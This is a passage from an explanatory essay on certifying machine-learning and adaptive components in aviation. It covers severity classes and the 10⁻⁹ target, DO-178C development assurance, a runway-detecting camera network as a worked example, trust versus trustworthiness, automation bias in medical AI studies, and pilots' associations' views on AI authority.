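# Certifying learning and adaptive components inside autonomous systems

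## What a certifier has to establish

Certification is an authority's formal decision that a product meets the rules for its intended use, based on evidence supplied by the applicant, usually the manufacturer. Airliners need this decision before they carry passengers. Cars and medical devices go through similar processes, but the arrangements vary. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, European authorities approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it, and the US Food and Drug Administration reviews the riskier medical devices before they reach the market. Aviation has the most developed method, and the dominant authorities are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

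Aviation certification developed around parts that engineers specify, build and then check against the specification. Software came under the same method in the early 1980s. A component trained from data fits this method badly because nobody wrote down how it should turn its inputs into outputs. A component that keeps changing in service fits it even worse.

### Who carries the burden of proof

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes how work on a new aircraft type begins. The authority consults the manufacturer, decides which regulations apply, and adds special conditions where it sees a need. The manufacturer then proposes how the design will comply, and from then on the burden is on the manufacturer. Under the main American guidance on aircraft systems, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the applicant must work out how to show compliance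 and get the FAA to agree. The applicant must also justify the assumptions, data and techniques behind the analysis. If a critical assumption can't be validated, the applicant must either add extra caution or show that the conclusion holds anyway. Engineers whom the FAA approves but the manufacturers employ do much of the daily checking. Rushby admits that this looks like a conflict of interest, but gives the defence that insiders know their systems better than outside reviewers could.

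A certifier has to decide before the system is used because evidence from service comes too late. The worst failures should be so rare that the first sign of a design flaw may be a crash, and by then every aircraft of that type is flying with the same flaw.

It also has to hold for every condition that the approval permits. An operator may use any corner of the envelope in the flight manual, so the FAA expects systems to work throughout it, in turbulence, lightning and rain. Nor may the applicant discount a hard condition for being uncommon. If the approval includes landing in very low visibility, the analyst should usually set the probability of meeting that visibility at 1, as if every landing took place in it. For a single component, engineers call the stated set of conditions its operational design domain: the weather, lighting, speeds and types of runway in which it is meant to work.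 (Pilots and airlines need something else besides, namely to know when to lean on the component on a particular day.)

The FAA uses "system" to mean a defined combination of parts that performs one or more functions. A component is one of those parts, such as a sensor, a computer or a program. The FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines. Rushby explains that software gets no certificate by itself because hazards often arise from interactions between parts that their designers thought were separate. In one incident, false signals that a thrust reverser had unlatched caused the slats on the front edge of the wing to retract during take-off.

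### Severity classes and numerical targets

The safety analysis begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers ask what happens if each function of the aircraft and its systems stops or goes wrong. Rushby notes that a function working wrongly is often more serious than one that has stopped. Engineers call each bad outcome a failure condition and put it in one of five classes by the severity of its effects. The class determines the maximum allowed probability of the condition and how rigorously developers must build any software that could cause it.

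| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level of the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, much heavier workload, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
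| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³, with no calculation needed | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No target | E |

The probability is an average. Engineers predict how many times the condition will occur over the lives of all aircraft of the type, then divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly. These figures apply to transport aircraft, meaning airliners and the larger business jets. The FAA tolerates higher probabilities for many light aircraft, though it sorts failures in much the same way. But according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to hold electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas to the same one-in-a-billion limit.

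That number has a humbler origin than its precision suggests. In the 1960s, as the FAA recounts, British regulators were working out rules for Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That gave a ceiling of one in ten million hours for all such faults together. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

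10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Rushby derives the same figure another way. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten catastrophic failure conditions, and none of these should occur in the life of the fleet, then the probability of each condition must be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Modern fleets are far larger and fly far more, but the FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed using it have proved acceptably safe. The agency warns that the figure is neither a forecast of the accident rate nor a goal for it.

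Besides meeting the numerical target, a design must ensure that no single failure can lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Designers must assume that any one element will fail on any flight. The FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, so the failure of two pumps that share a power supply may count as one.

### Rigour in place of a failure rate

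A pump wears out at a rate that can be estimated from service records, but a program does not wear out. Any mistake in the program is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever the inputs reach it. The FAA therefore distinguishes failures from errors. A failure is an occurrence that stops a part from functioning as intended. An error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, which may cause a failure but does not count as one.

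The numerical targets apply to failure conditions of the aircraft, and software receives no failure probability of its own. In a 2015 mailing-list post, *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, engineer Mike Ellims gave the reason after talking with the heads of an FAA certification panel. He wrote that the agency did not believe anyone could reliably calculate one. This account is second-hand, but it agrees with the written guidance. For complex systems, where exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical, the applicant may instead use development assurance. The FAA defines this as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected their errors. The severity of the failure condition determines how much of this work the applicant must do.

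A software level, such as Level A, describes how thoroughly people specified, reviewed and tested the software. Handbooks commonly print Level A beside 10⁻⁹, as the testing company Rapita Systems does, but that figure is the target for the catastrophic condition to which the software might contribute. The pairing suggests that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, which nobody has calculated. Under DO-178C, the industry's current guidance on airborne software, Level A has 71 objectives, Level B 69 and Level C 62. The levels differ more in how much independent checking they require. People independent of the developers must satisfy 33 of the objectives at Level A and only eight at Level C.

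### Checking requirements, code and tests against one another

Three documents guide the work for most civil aircraft. SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the aircraft and its systems, ARP4761A gives methods for safety analysis, and DO-178C covers software. None of them is law. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) recognises the previous edition of ARP4754 as one acceptable method, and applicants may propose others.

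Engineers work down from what the aircraft must do to the code the computer executes. They derive requirements for each system from the hazard assessment, then requirements for the software and, from Level C upwards, a more detailed layer of requirements from which programmers write code. Validation means checking that the requirements describe what is needed, and verification means checking that the product meets them. Engineers also keep traceability records, which link each requirement in both directions to the code and tests that fulfil it.

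Tracing code back to requirements matters as much as tracing requirements forward to code. At Level A, the tests must make every decision in the code come out both true and false, and must show that each condition inside a decision can change its outcome. Engineers write the tests from the requirements but measure their coverage on the code. If thorough tests of the requirements leave some lines unexecuted, either a requirement is missing or the code does something nobody asked for. Rushby counts finding these problems as a separate purpose of the rule, alongside thorough testing, because code that looks unreachable has sometimes turned out to be reachable.

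DO-178C relies on an argument that it does not state. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), written for the FAA, reconstructs it as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. At Level D, the lowest level that has objectives, the core argument is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety because the software requirements faithfully refine the system requirements and the executable code satisfies the software requirements. The conclusion about safety holds only if a separate safety process got the system requirements right. Holloway and Graydon also found that the guidance often does not explain why a particular set of objectives is enough to support the conclusion drawn from it.

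Some regulators ask applicants to write a safety case themselves, which lets them fit the argument to an unusual design. The resulting case can still be poor. After a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless.

Rushby presses on a gap in the aviation scheme. The targets at the top are rates of failure, while the objectives at the bottom concern correctness, and the higher levels simply require more of them. Why should more evidence of correctness mean fewer failures? His answer, which builds on work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, is to treat the claim as one about perfection. Perfect software would never suffer a safety failure however long it ran. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but one can hold a degree of belief in it, and good development raises that degree. Then:

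P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, given that it is imperfect).

Nuclear regulators set the probability of imperfection at 1 and rely on heavy testing to push the probability that imperfect software fails below about one in a thousand. Aviation assumes that imperfect software will fail, and relies entirely on making imperfection unlikely. Rushby doubts that Level A achieves a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour this way. Judging from incidents in which software played a part, he suggests the real rate is perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. If the testing of whole aircraft accounts for a factor of a thousand, the chance that Level A software is imperfect is about one in ten thousand. Rushby presents these figures as rough guesses.

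The record is nonetheless good. When Rushby wrote, investigators had ascribed no crash in passenger service to software error. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The software was behaving as its requirements specified. Rushby had already seen this pattern in lesser incidents, essentially all of which stemmed from improper requirements and none from programming errors. Verification seems to work better than validation. It remains unclear how much of the good record is due to the standards rather than to experienced companies and careful accident investigation. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, concede that there is little evidence on whether standards for safety-critical software "work".

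### Parts that learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, passes the sum through a fixed curve and sends the result to the next layer. The weights determine whether the network turns a photograph into noise or into the position of a runway.

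Training finds the useful set. In supervised learning, the usual approach for safety-critical uses, engineers collect examples with the correct answer attached. They start the weights, written θ, at some initial values, run the examples through, and compute a loss L(θ) that measures how far the outputs lie from the correct answers. Then they change every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

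θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L(θ) is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and η is the size of the step, which the engineers choose. They repeat this many thousands of times. Success on the training examples proves little, since a large network can partly memorise them, so the engineers hold some examples back and test on those. What they want is generalisation, good performance on inputs the network has not met before. As Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, puts it, "the data is the algorithm".

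When training ends, the developers can freeze the weights. The result is a learned component, whose behaviour came from data but no longer changes, so the certifier examines the same function that will fly. It can give the same output every time it receives the same image.

Unlike a conventional component, an adaptive one keeps changing in service. A conventional flight controller compares the state the pilot wants with the actual state and computes a command to close the gap. Its designers show that this rule is stable for a mathematical model of the aircraft, with margins for dents, dirt and changes in weight, and programmers then implement exactly that rule. An adaptive controller alters its own parameters in flight when the aircraft departs from the model. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* identifies two problems for a certifier. Two mechanisms now share the task and may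 interfere with each other, and the model engineers would use to check stability takes shape only during the flight.

The training method does not determine whether a component keeps learning in deployment. Goodloe describes reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, as learning that happens in deployment. Developers more often run it in simulation and freeze the result, which is then a learned component like any other.

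### A camera that finds the runway

Suppose a light aircraft carries a forward-facing camera. A neural network finds the runway in each image and passes a position to the autopilot, which flies the approach. The example is realistic, since EASA's provisional guidance on machine learning includes, as a worked case, a visual landing guidance system developed with the company Daedalean.

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, built a network of this sort at Stanford. It divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 square patches and turns each patch into a list of 384 numbers. For each of four points on the runway, typically its corners, a small final stage gives every patch a weight and takes the weighted average of the patches' positions. Since the runway's real dimensions and location are known,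 a further calculation can work out the camera's position from where the points appear in the image. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position hundreds of metres from the true one, mostly along the line of approach.

The instrument landing system is the conventional way to guide an autopilot to a runway. Antennas on the ground send overlapping radio beams that carry two different tones, and a receiver in the aircraft compares the strengths of the tones. The aircraft is on the correct line when the tones are equally strong, and any difference shows which way it has strayed and by how much.

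The hazard assessment treats the two alike because it is based on effects. If guidance is lost but a warning sounds and the pilot has time to climb away, the condition may be no worse than major. If the guidance is wrong and nothing reveals the error, the autopilot may fly the aircraft into the ground short of the runway, which is catastrophic unless somebody intervenes. Under the FAA guidance, an applicant who wants credit for the pilot's intervention must verify that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. The applicant may not assign a probability to pilot error, because the FAA does not consider this feasible.

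From there the questions differ. For the radio receiver, the certifier would ask how often its electronics fail, how it copes with interference and reflected signals, and whether it shows a warning flag when the signal is missing or weak. Engineers can state the requirement for its software completely: for each difference between the tones, it must show the corresponding deviation within a set tolerance. They can trace that requirement to particular lines of code and test it across the whole range of differences.

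For the camera, the certifier would first want the operational design domain, including which runways it covers, at what distances, in what light, and with how much haze, snow or standing water. Valentin and colleagues trained on images from two simulators and two satellite sources, so an applicant who did the same would have to show that such images adequately represent what this camera records on this aircraft. The applicant would also have to explain how the network identifies which of several parallel runways the pilot intends to use, and what happens when no runway is in view. The final stage of the Stanford network takes a weighted average, which always yields a point, so it will produce four corners even for a picture of a motorway or a ploughed field unless some other part of the system rejects them.

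Duplicating a neural network gives less protection than duplicating hardware whose faults are independent. Suppose that each of two radio receivers gives an undetected false reading once in 100,000 hours because of random electronic faults. If the faults are independent, both receivers will give false readings in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But two copies of one network looking at the same glare on the same wet runway will probably make the same mistake, which counts as a single failure under the FAA's definition. Two receivers running identical software also share programming errors, but the applicant can address those with development assurance, which ties each requirement to its code and tests. For a network required to "find the corners of the runway", the applicant can trace the requirement only to images and weights, and no particular weight corresponds to any part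 of it.

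## Trust, trustworthiness and assurance: what certifiers, operators and users each need

People tend to use the word "trust" for two problems that have different causes and remedies. Pilots might switch off the runway camera even though its maker has satisfied the authority. Or private pilots might have happily used the camera's network for years in a tablet app that no authority has examined.

*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) distinguishes the three terms in its title. Tate works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, while trustworthiness is the system's own quality of deserving to be depended on. A system is assured when the relevant authority has enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to permit its use in stated settings. Tate compares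 today's developers with the early civil engineers, who often found it easier to build a bridge than to work out how much weight it could carry.

Trust also differs from reliance, which is a behaviour. A pilot may distrust the camera and still follow it because the workload is high or the airline's procedures require it.

Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

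1. If people use it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
2. If people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing anything undesirable.
3. The people it is meant to work with will dependably use it correctly.

Without the definition's last condition, a manufacturer could make a system count as trustworthy by writing instructions so strict that every accident was misuse. Tate's example is a self-driving car that occasionally needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. People are very bad at watching a machine when they have nothing else to do, so the car isn't trustworthy, however well it drives the rest of the time. For the runway camera, correct use includes noticing a warning and climbing away. The same camera could therefore be trustworthy with airline crews who have practised this but not with weekend pilots who haven't.

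### Why trust cannot be built in

Tate argues that nobody can "build in" any kind of trust that matters, although executives and officials often say that developers must do so.

Several groups have to accept a system, and each has different concerns. A vendor wants to know that it will make money without too much liability, a buyer that it is worth the price, and a regulator that it meets the rules. The public wants to know that it won't harm people who never bought it. In the armed forces, the commander who deploys a system needs assurance, while the person operating it needs to know when to rely on it.

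Tate points out that each of these attitudes depends on things outside the design. An operator's trust shifts with training, familiarity and the system's recent behaviour. A regulator's confidence depends on someone producing evidence and arranging it into an argument, usually an assurance case. The public may respond to things that a regulator would ignore. For example, when American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 MAX to service in December 2020, it publicised that the first flight carried the airline's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother.

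The last premise is that no known design technique produces the right attitude in operators, regulators and the public ahead of time. Trust differs in this way from durability, which a tailor can build into a coat without consulting anyone. Finding an arrangement that works usually takes a good deal of trial and error with the people concerned. Trust therefore takes deliberate work beyond design and testing.

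The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but it may contradict fewer people than Tate suggests. Tate mainly criticizes a 2016 chapter by Palmer, Selwyn and Zwillinger, which says that trust, like quality, must be built into a system. Tate concedes that they were describing trustworthy systems, so much of the dispute is about a word, although a project that believes it has built trust in may see little reason to pay for training and evidence. Tate's definition also blurs the contrast between trust and trustworthiness. If trustworthiness includes correct use by real people, which depends on training and experience, developers can't build all of that in either. Tate partly accepts this. Good design alone won't be enough, but designers still have to settle early how people and machine will share the work, because later changes to training or displays usually can't fix a bad arrangement.

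### Different questions about the same camera

The certifier, the pilot and the passenger all want the approach to end safely, but they make different decisions about it, at different times and with different information.

| Who | Question | When | Evidence that helps | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier | Is the system acceptably safe in every condition the approval permits? | Before service, and again when the design changes | Hazard assessment, verification results, evidence about the training data, trials with representative crews | A wrong yes puts the same flaw in every aircraft of the type. A wrong no withholds a useful system. |
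| Operator (here the pilot) | Should I follow the guidance on this approach? | On each flight, sometimes within seconds | Training, warnings, other instruments, the view outside | Following bad guidance may cause a crash. Rejecting good guidance adds work and may mean a needless second approach. |
| User or passenger | Should I travel on this aircraft? | When booking or boarding | The approval itself, the accident record, the airline's reputation | Accepting a bad system exposes people who cannot intervene. Refusing a good one loses its benefits and may lead to riskier travel. |

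A certifier's estimate of the average failure rate is of limited use to a pilot. Even if catastrophic failures average one in a billion hours, the pilot can't use that figure to determine whether glare on a wet runway is causing the network to make errors tonight. Two hundred good approaches also give a certifier little evidence that catastrophic failures are that rare.

The pilot can go wrong in two directions. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. They can be written as two separate rates:

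over-reliance = P(person follows the output | the output is wrong)

under-reliance = P(person rejects the output | the output is right).

Suppose the camera gives good guidance on 99 approaches out of 100. A pilot who always follows it will make the right choice 99% of the time but never reject bad guidance, so under-reliance is zero and over-reliance is 100%. Asking pilots how much they trust the camera measures neither rate. Researchers call trust calibrated when a person's confidence matches what the system can do. Checking for this requires showing people both good and bad outputs and seeing which they follow.

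### Transparency and training as part of verification

If a system's safety depends on how people use it, perhaps certifiers should count those people's understanding of the system as evidence. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) propose roughly this in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* for military systems that can respond to situations nobody programmed them for. Developers can't test every combination of events in such systems, and certification now relies heavily on a human pilot to deal with whatever the tests missed, which loses much of the benefit of autonomy.

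Their proposal has two parts. Transparency, meaning information that gives people and machine a shared picture of what is going on and what the machine is meant to do, would help to verify that the system is trustworthy. Training in varied scenarios would then validate the operators' trust in it. They take their kinds of transparency from an earlier model by Lyons, and each can be illustrated with the runway camera:

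- Intention: what the system is for and what it gives priority to. Pilots should know whether the camera will keep giving guidance when it is doubtful or withdraw it early.
- Task: what it is doing now, how far it has got and whether it has made a mistake. The display might show which runway the network has picked out.
- Analytic: how it works and why it might err. Pilots could learn that a small error in the image becomes a large error in distance.
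- Environment: what conditions it has detected and how they limit it, such as haze or low sun.
- Teamwork: who is responsible for what, and when control passes between them.
- Human state: the condition of the operator, such as fatigue. Lyons and colleagues name this kind but do not develop it.

Designers, testers and users need different things for each aspect of the system. For its task, a designer should be able to trace the system's behaviour to code, a tester should see it meet its standards in diverse scenarios, and a user should be able to anticipate what it will do next.

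The training would use scaffolding, a teaching method in which instructors give a learner a lot of help at first and withdraw it as the exercises get harder. An instructor might slow a scenario down, point out a cue the pilot has missed, or ask the pilot to explain a decision. The scenarios should include failed communications, contradictory sensor readings and tasks the system does badly. Lyons and colleagues reason that experts judge a system's trustworthiness better than novices do, and that the evaluation has to train its own experts because a new system has none yet.

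This is plainly right for one purpose, which is assessing Tate's condition that people will use the system correctly. Applicants who rely on the crew's response to a warning must already verify that response, and scenario training can show where crews fail.

It is much weaker as evidence about the software. A few thousand practice approaches can't reveal a failure that should occur less than once in a billion hours. Designers are also expected to trace behaviour to code, but a learned component lacks that link. Lyons and colleagues admit that neural networks are among the hardest systems to explain. They say only that their method could add to current practice and potentially reduce its burden, and they do not ask authorities to drop existing requirements. The article reports no trial of the method, so the reduction is untested.

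Explanations can raise trust without improving anyone's judgement. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner in which a robot guided people to a meeting room in a virtual building. An emergency then began, and the robot offered to lead them to an exit. People who had seen the robot lose its way tended not to follow it. An apology or explanation straight after the mistake made no difference, but the same words just before the decision to evacuate restored trust completely. The robot was no better at finding its way, so the change in trust came from the timing.

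*The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports experiments in which people looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated detector. Learning why the detector might err made people trust and rely on it more, even when the trust was unwarranted. The study is therefore weak evidence that explaining a system helps people to judge it, though it has been cited for that claim. A certifier who accepted higher trust as a sign of success could have approved training that increased over-reliance. Evidence from training should therefore report how often users accept bad outputs and how often they reject good ones, and the scenarios should include enough bad outputs to estimate over-reliance.

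### Explanations for engineers and explanations for pilots

An explanation that satisfies a regulator may be useless to an operator. Tate objects that people talk about transparency as though enough of it would show everyone the same thing. In Europe, EASA's guidance reflects this difference in audience by treating development and post-operation explainability separately from operational explainability. It defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing.

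Development and post-operation explainability serves engineers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators, who have time and want detail. Before approval of the runway camera, an engineer might use a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output, and find that the network locates the runway partly by a road beside it. A certifier would want to know, because the road won't be there at another airport. Inspecting the network's internals can reveal much more than a saliency map. After a landing short of the runway, an investigator would want the recorded images, the positions the network produced, the confidence attached to them, and whether conditions were inside the operational design domain. EASA expects designers to provide that kind of monitoring and recording. It also regards learning assurance, the evidence about data,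 training and generalisation, as a prerequisite, so a good explanation can't make up for a badly trained network.

Operational explainability is for the pilot, who has a few seconds to take in an explanation. A saliency map would distract the pilot at a height of 100 metres. An outline of the detected runway over the camera image would let the pilot compare it with the view ahead, and a short message such as "guidance unreliable: glare" would indicate what to do and roughly why. EASA expects applicants to weigh the value of detail against the effort of absorbing it. The explanation should generally come before any action that will affect the flight. EASA's example is lowering the undercarriage, which changes how the aircraft performs. In an emergency, the explanation may have to wait until afterwards. Some of it can be given much earlier, in training, to help pilots interpret the system later.

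How much explanation the pilot needs depends on what the system does. EASA expects no new explanations for a system that only enhances what a person perceives. The user needs them once the system supports decisions or takes actions, and they become unnecessary when there is no longer a human user. Engineers and investigators need explanations in all these cases. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released for comment a proposed third issue of this guidance, which extends it to operations where the human user may be remote or absent.

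EASA suggests adjusting the level of detail in explanations partly to the user's trust in the system, because trusting users may accept less and doubtful ones may ask for more. This looks risky unless the trust is deserved, since a pilot who trusts the camera too much is the one who most needs to hear about its limits. EASA does recognise elsewhere that explaining a malfunction won't and shouldn't increase trust.

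### Approved and switched off, popular and unapproved

EASA warns that poor interaction can lead people to turn a system off. For example, the approved runway camera might sound an alarm in every light haze, usually when its guidance is good, until crews get tired of this and disable it. The camera would still be formally assured, and its guidance might be accurate, but it would fail Tate's condition about people, and the safety analysis would no longer describe how crews fly the aircraft. How much this matters depends on what the approval allowed. Crews who use the camera only as an extra check in clear weather would lose that check, while crews who need it to land in low visibility would have to stop making those landings. Telling crews to trust the camera more would be a poor remedy, because they learned to ignore it from its alarms.

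Air traffic controllers on Guam had a system that warned them when an aircraft was too low for the terrain. It produced so many unwanted alarms that the FAA suppressed its warnings across almost all of the area it covered. On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 struck a hill about three nautical miles short of the runway, killing 228 people. In its 2000 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash mainly to the crew's handling of the approach and named the FAA's decision to suppress the warnings as a contributing factor.

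The tablet app presents the reverse problem. Its users may be sincere and experienced, but pilots who had a bad fright with it have probably stopped using it, and those who remain rarely know how far the displayed position was from the true one. Their trust in the app is therefore poor evidence that it is trustworthy. Their experience could become better evidence if the developer recorded every approach, compared each output with the aircraft's true position, and counted the failures. The lack of formal approval does not show that the app is dangerous, either. Tate thinks some systems are held back by the difficulty of establishing how trustworthy they are, rather than by any lack of trustworthiness.

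Many doctors who use general-purpose chatbots are in much the same position as the app's users. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Half received the advice unaltered. For the others, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. The average diagnostic score was about 85% with unaltered advice and 73% with the flawed advice, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

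Trained professionals who were free to ignore the advice were still less accurate when it was wrong. The trial was small, and it had no untrained group and no group working without advice, so it can't show whether the training reduced over-reliance or whether the flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. It also tested a general course, whereas Lyons and colleagues want people to practise on the failures of the particular system they will use.

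The result bears on how much evidence authorities should ask for. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argued that this should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. Under this proposal, aviation organisations might not need to qualify an AI tool if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. That is reasonable as long as people actually do this checking. If they check less carefully as they grow used to a tool, someone has to keep testing whether the verification is still thorough.

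### What happened with mammography

Breast screening provides a long record of skilled people using an approved computer aid. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marked suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to look at again. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and Medicare began paying extra for it in 2002. Most American screening clinics came to use it, at a cost of more than $400 million a year.

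*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography with and without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined how computer-aided detection (CAD) performed in practice. The study compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD against 129,807 read without it. The images came from 323,973 women at 66 American facilities between 2003 and 2009, and 271 radiologists read them. The study used cancer registries to identify women diagnosed with cancer within a year.

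| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that the radiologists caught (sensitivity) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared (specificity) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screenings | 4.1 | 4.1 |

CAD brought no measurable benefit. Among radiologists who had worked both with and without it, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% CI 0.29 to 0.97). One possible reason is that some of them relied too much on the software and looked less carefully at areas it had left unmarked. The study can't confirm this, because it recorded results rather than where radiologists looked. It was also observational, so the groups may have differed in ways the statistical adjustments missed.

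Tate uses this case to show that success in controlled experiments may not carry over to ordinary practice. He attributes the failure to a "laboratory effect", in which people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. The source for that effect is a 2008 paper by Gur and colleagues, which compared the same radiologists' readings in the clinic and in the laboratory. The paper gives a reason to distrust laboratory results in general, but it appeared seven years before Lehman's study and doesn't explain why CAD failed to help. Tate also writes that patient outcomes were sometimes worse, but Lehman and colleagues measured diagnostic accuracy, not outcomes such as survival.

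CAD of that generation is now obsolete. The software in the Swedish MASAI trial learned from large collections of mammograms and was used differently. It gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas in the images with higher scores. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to this arrangement or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it. False alarms rose from 1.4% to 1.5% of women, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings.

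Finding more cancers at screening isn't conclusive, because some of them might never have caused harm. The number of interval cancers, those found between screenings, is a more telling measure. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without. The trial's design allowed them to conclude that screening with the software was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

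Better software probably explains a good part of the difference, but the division of work also changed, and the trial can't separate the two effects. The trial is useful to certifiers because it tested the software and the radiologists together in routine screening, which is the combination that Tate's definition is about.

### The pilots' position

In December 2025, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) published a joint paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, which accepts AI as a support for people. The associations say AI should offer a pilot options, never a fixed outcome, and show how it arrived at them and with what confidence. The pilot should choose among the options, start any action, and be able to override any automation that uses AI output. The associations argue that as long as pilots remain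 accountable for the result, they need a matching degree of control. The associations also fear that if authority were shared, people might act to avoid blame instead of choosing the best course.

ECA and IFALPA take a view of trust close to Tate's. They call it inappropriate to foster trust in AI "as a branding exercise", and want trust to come from transparency, thorough certification and training. They say pilots should trust a system in proportion to what it can do, and challenge its outputs where necessary. They also insist on the same certification standard for AI as for any other aircraft system, and consider "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace their inputs, processing and decisions.

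The demand that outputs be traceable could mean two different things. In a literal sense, engineers can trace any output of a frozen neural network, because they can record every multiplication inside it. If tracing means giving a reason for each output in terms that a pilot or a requirements engineer would recognise, the runway network would probably fail, as would most networks of useful size. The rule that AI should never present a fixed outcome is also hard to apply to a camera that sends a single position to an autopilot. The position might count as a fixed outcome, or the pilot's ability to disconnect the autopilot might be enough to satisfy the rule.

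The associations disagree with EASA about how much authority AI should eventually have. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Its scheme allows for systems that act automatically under human oversight and, eventually, for systems with no human user. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article about the proposal, ECA cautions against rules that could be read as granting AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. The associations represent people whose jobs depend on the outcome, which is a reason to examine their case carefully but not to dismiss it.

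Their case is strongest in situations that no designer foresaw. It is weaker on the value of an override, because a pilot must first notice that something is wrong. EASA also says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. If the runway camera misjudges the distance by several hundred metres on a clear day, the pilot can look out of the window and disconnect the autopilot. In cloud, the pilot cannot see the runway, and the override is of little use unless an instrument independent of the camera reveals the error in time.

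## Showing intended behaviour when the function was learned from data

Because a pilot in cloud can't check the camera by eye, confidence in the runway network has to come from evidence gathered beforehand. For conventional software, certifiers know what that evidence looks like. A widely accepted argument explains why a learned function can't supply it:

1. To certify software, an applicant shows that it does what its requirements specify and nothing unintended that matters.
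2. The applicant shows this largely by tracing each requirement down to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back up to a requirement.
3. Developers use learning for functions whose requirements nobody can write in enough detail to program from.
4. A learned function therefore has no chain of requirements leading down to its weights.
5. So the usual evidence is missing.

The conclusion concerns evidence, and a network that lacks it may still work very well. The committee drafting the industry standard for machine learning in aviation gave the FAA the same diagnosis in August 2025. Its slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the low-level design that a machine develops as "not directly traceable to functional needs". (EUROCAE is the European body that writes standards for aviation electronics.)

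### What coverage tests measure in a network

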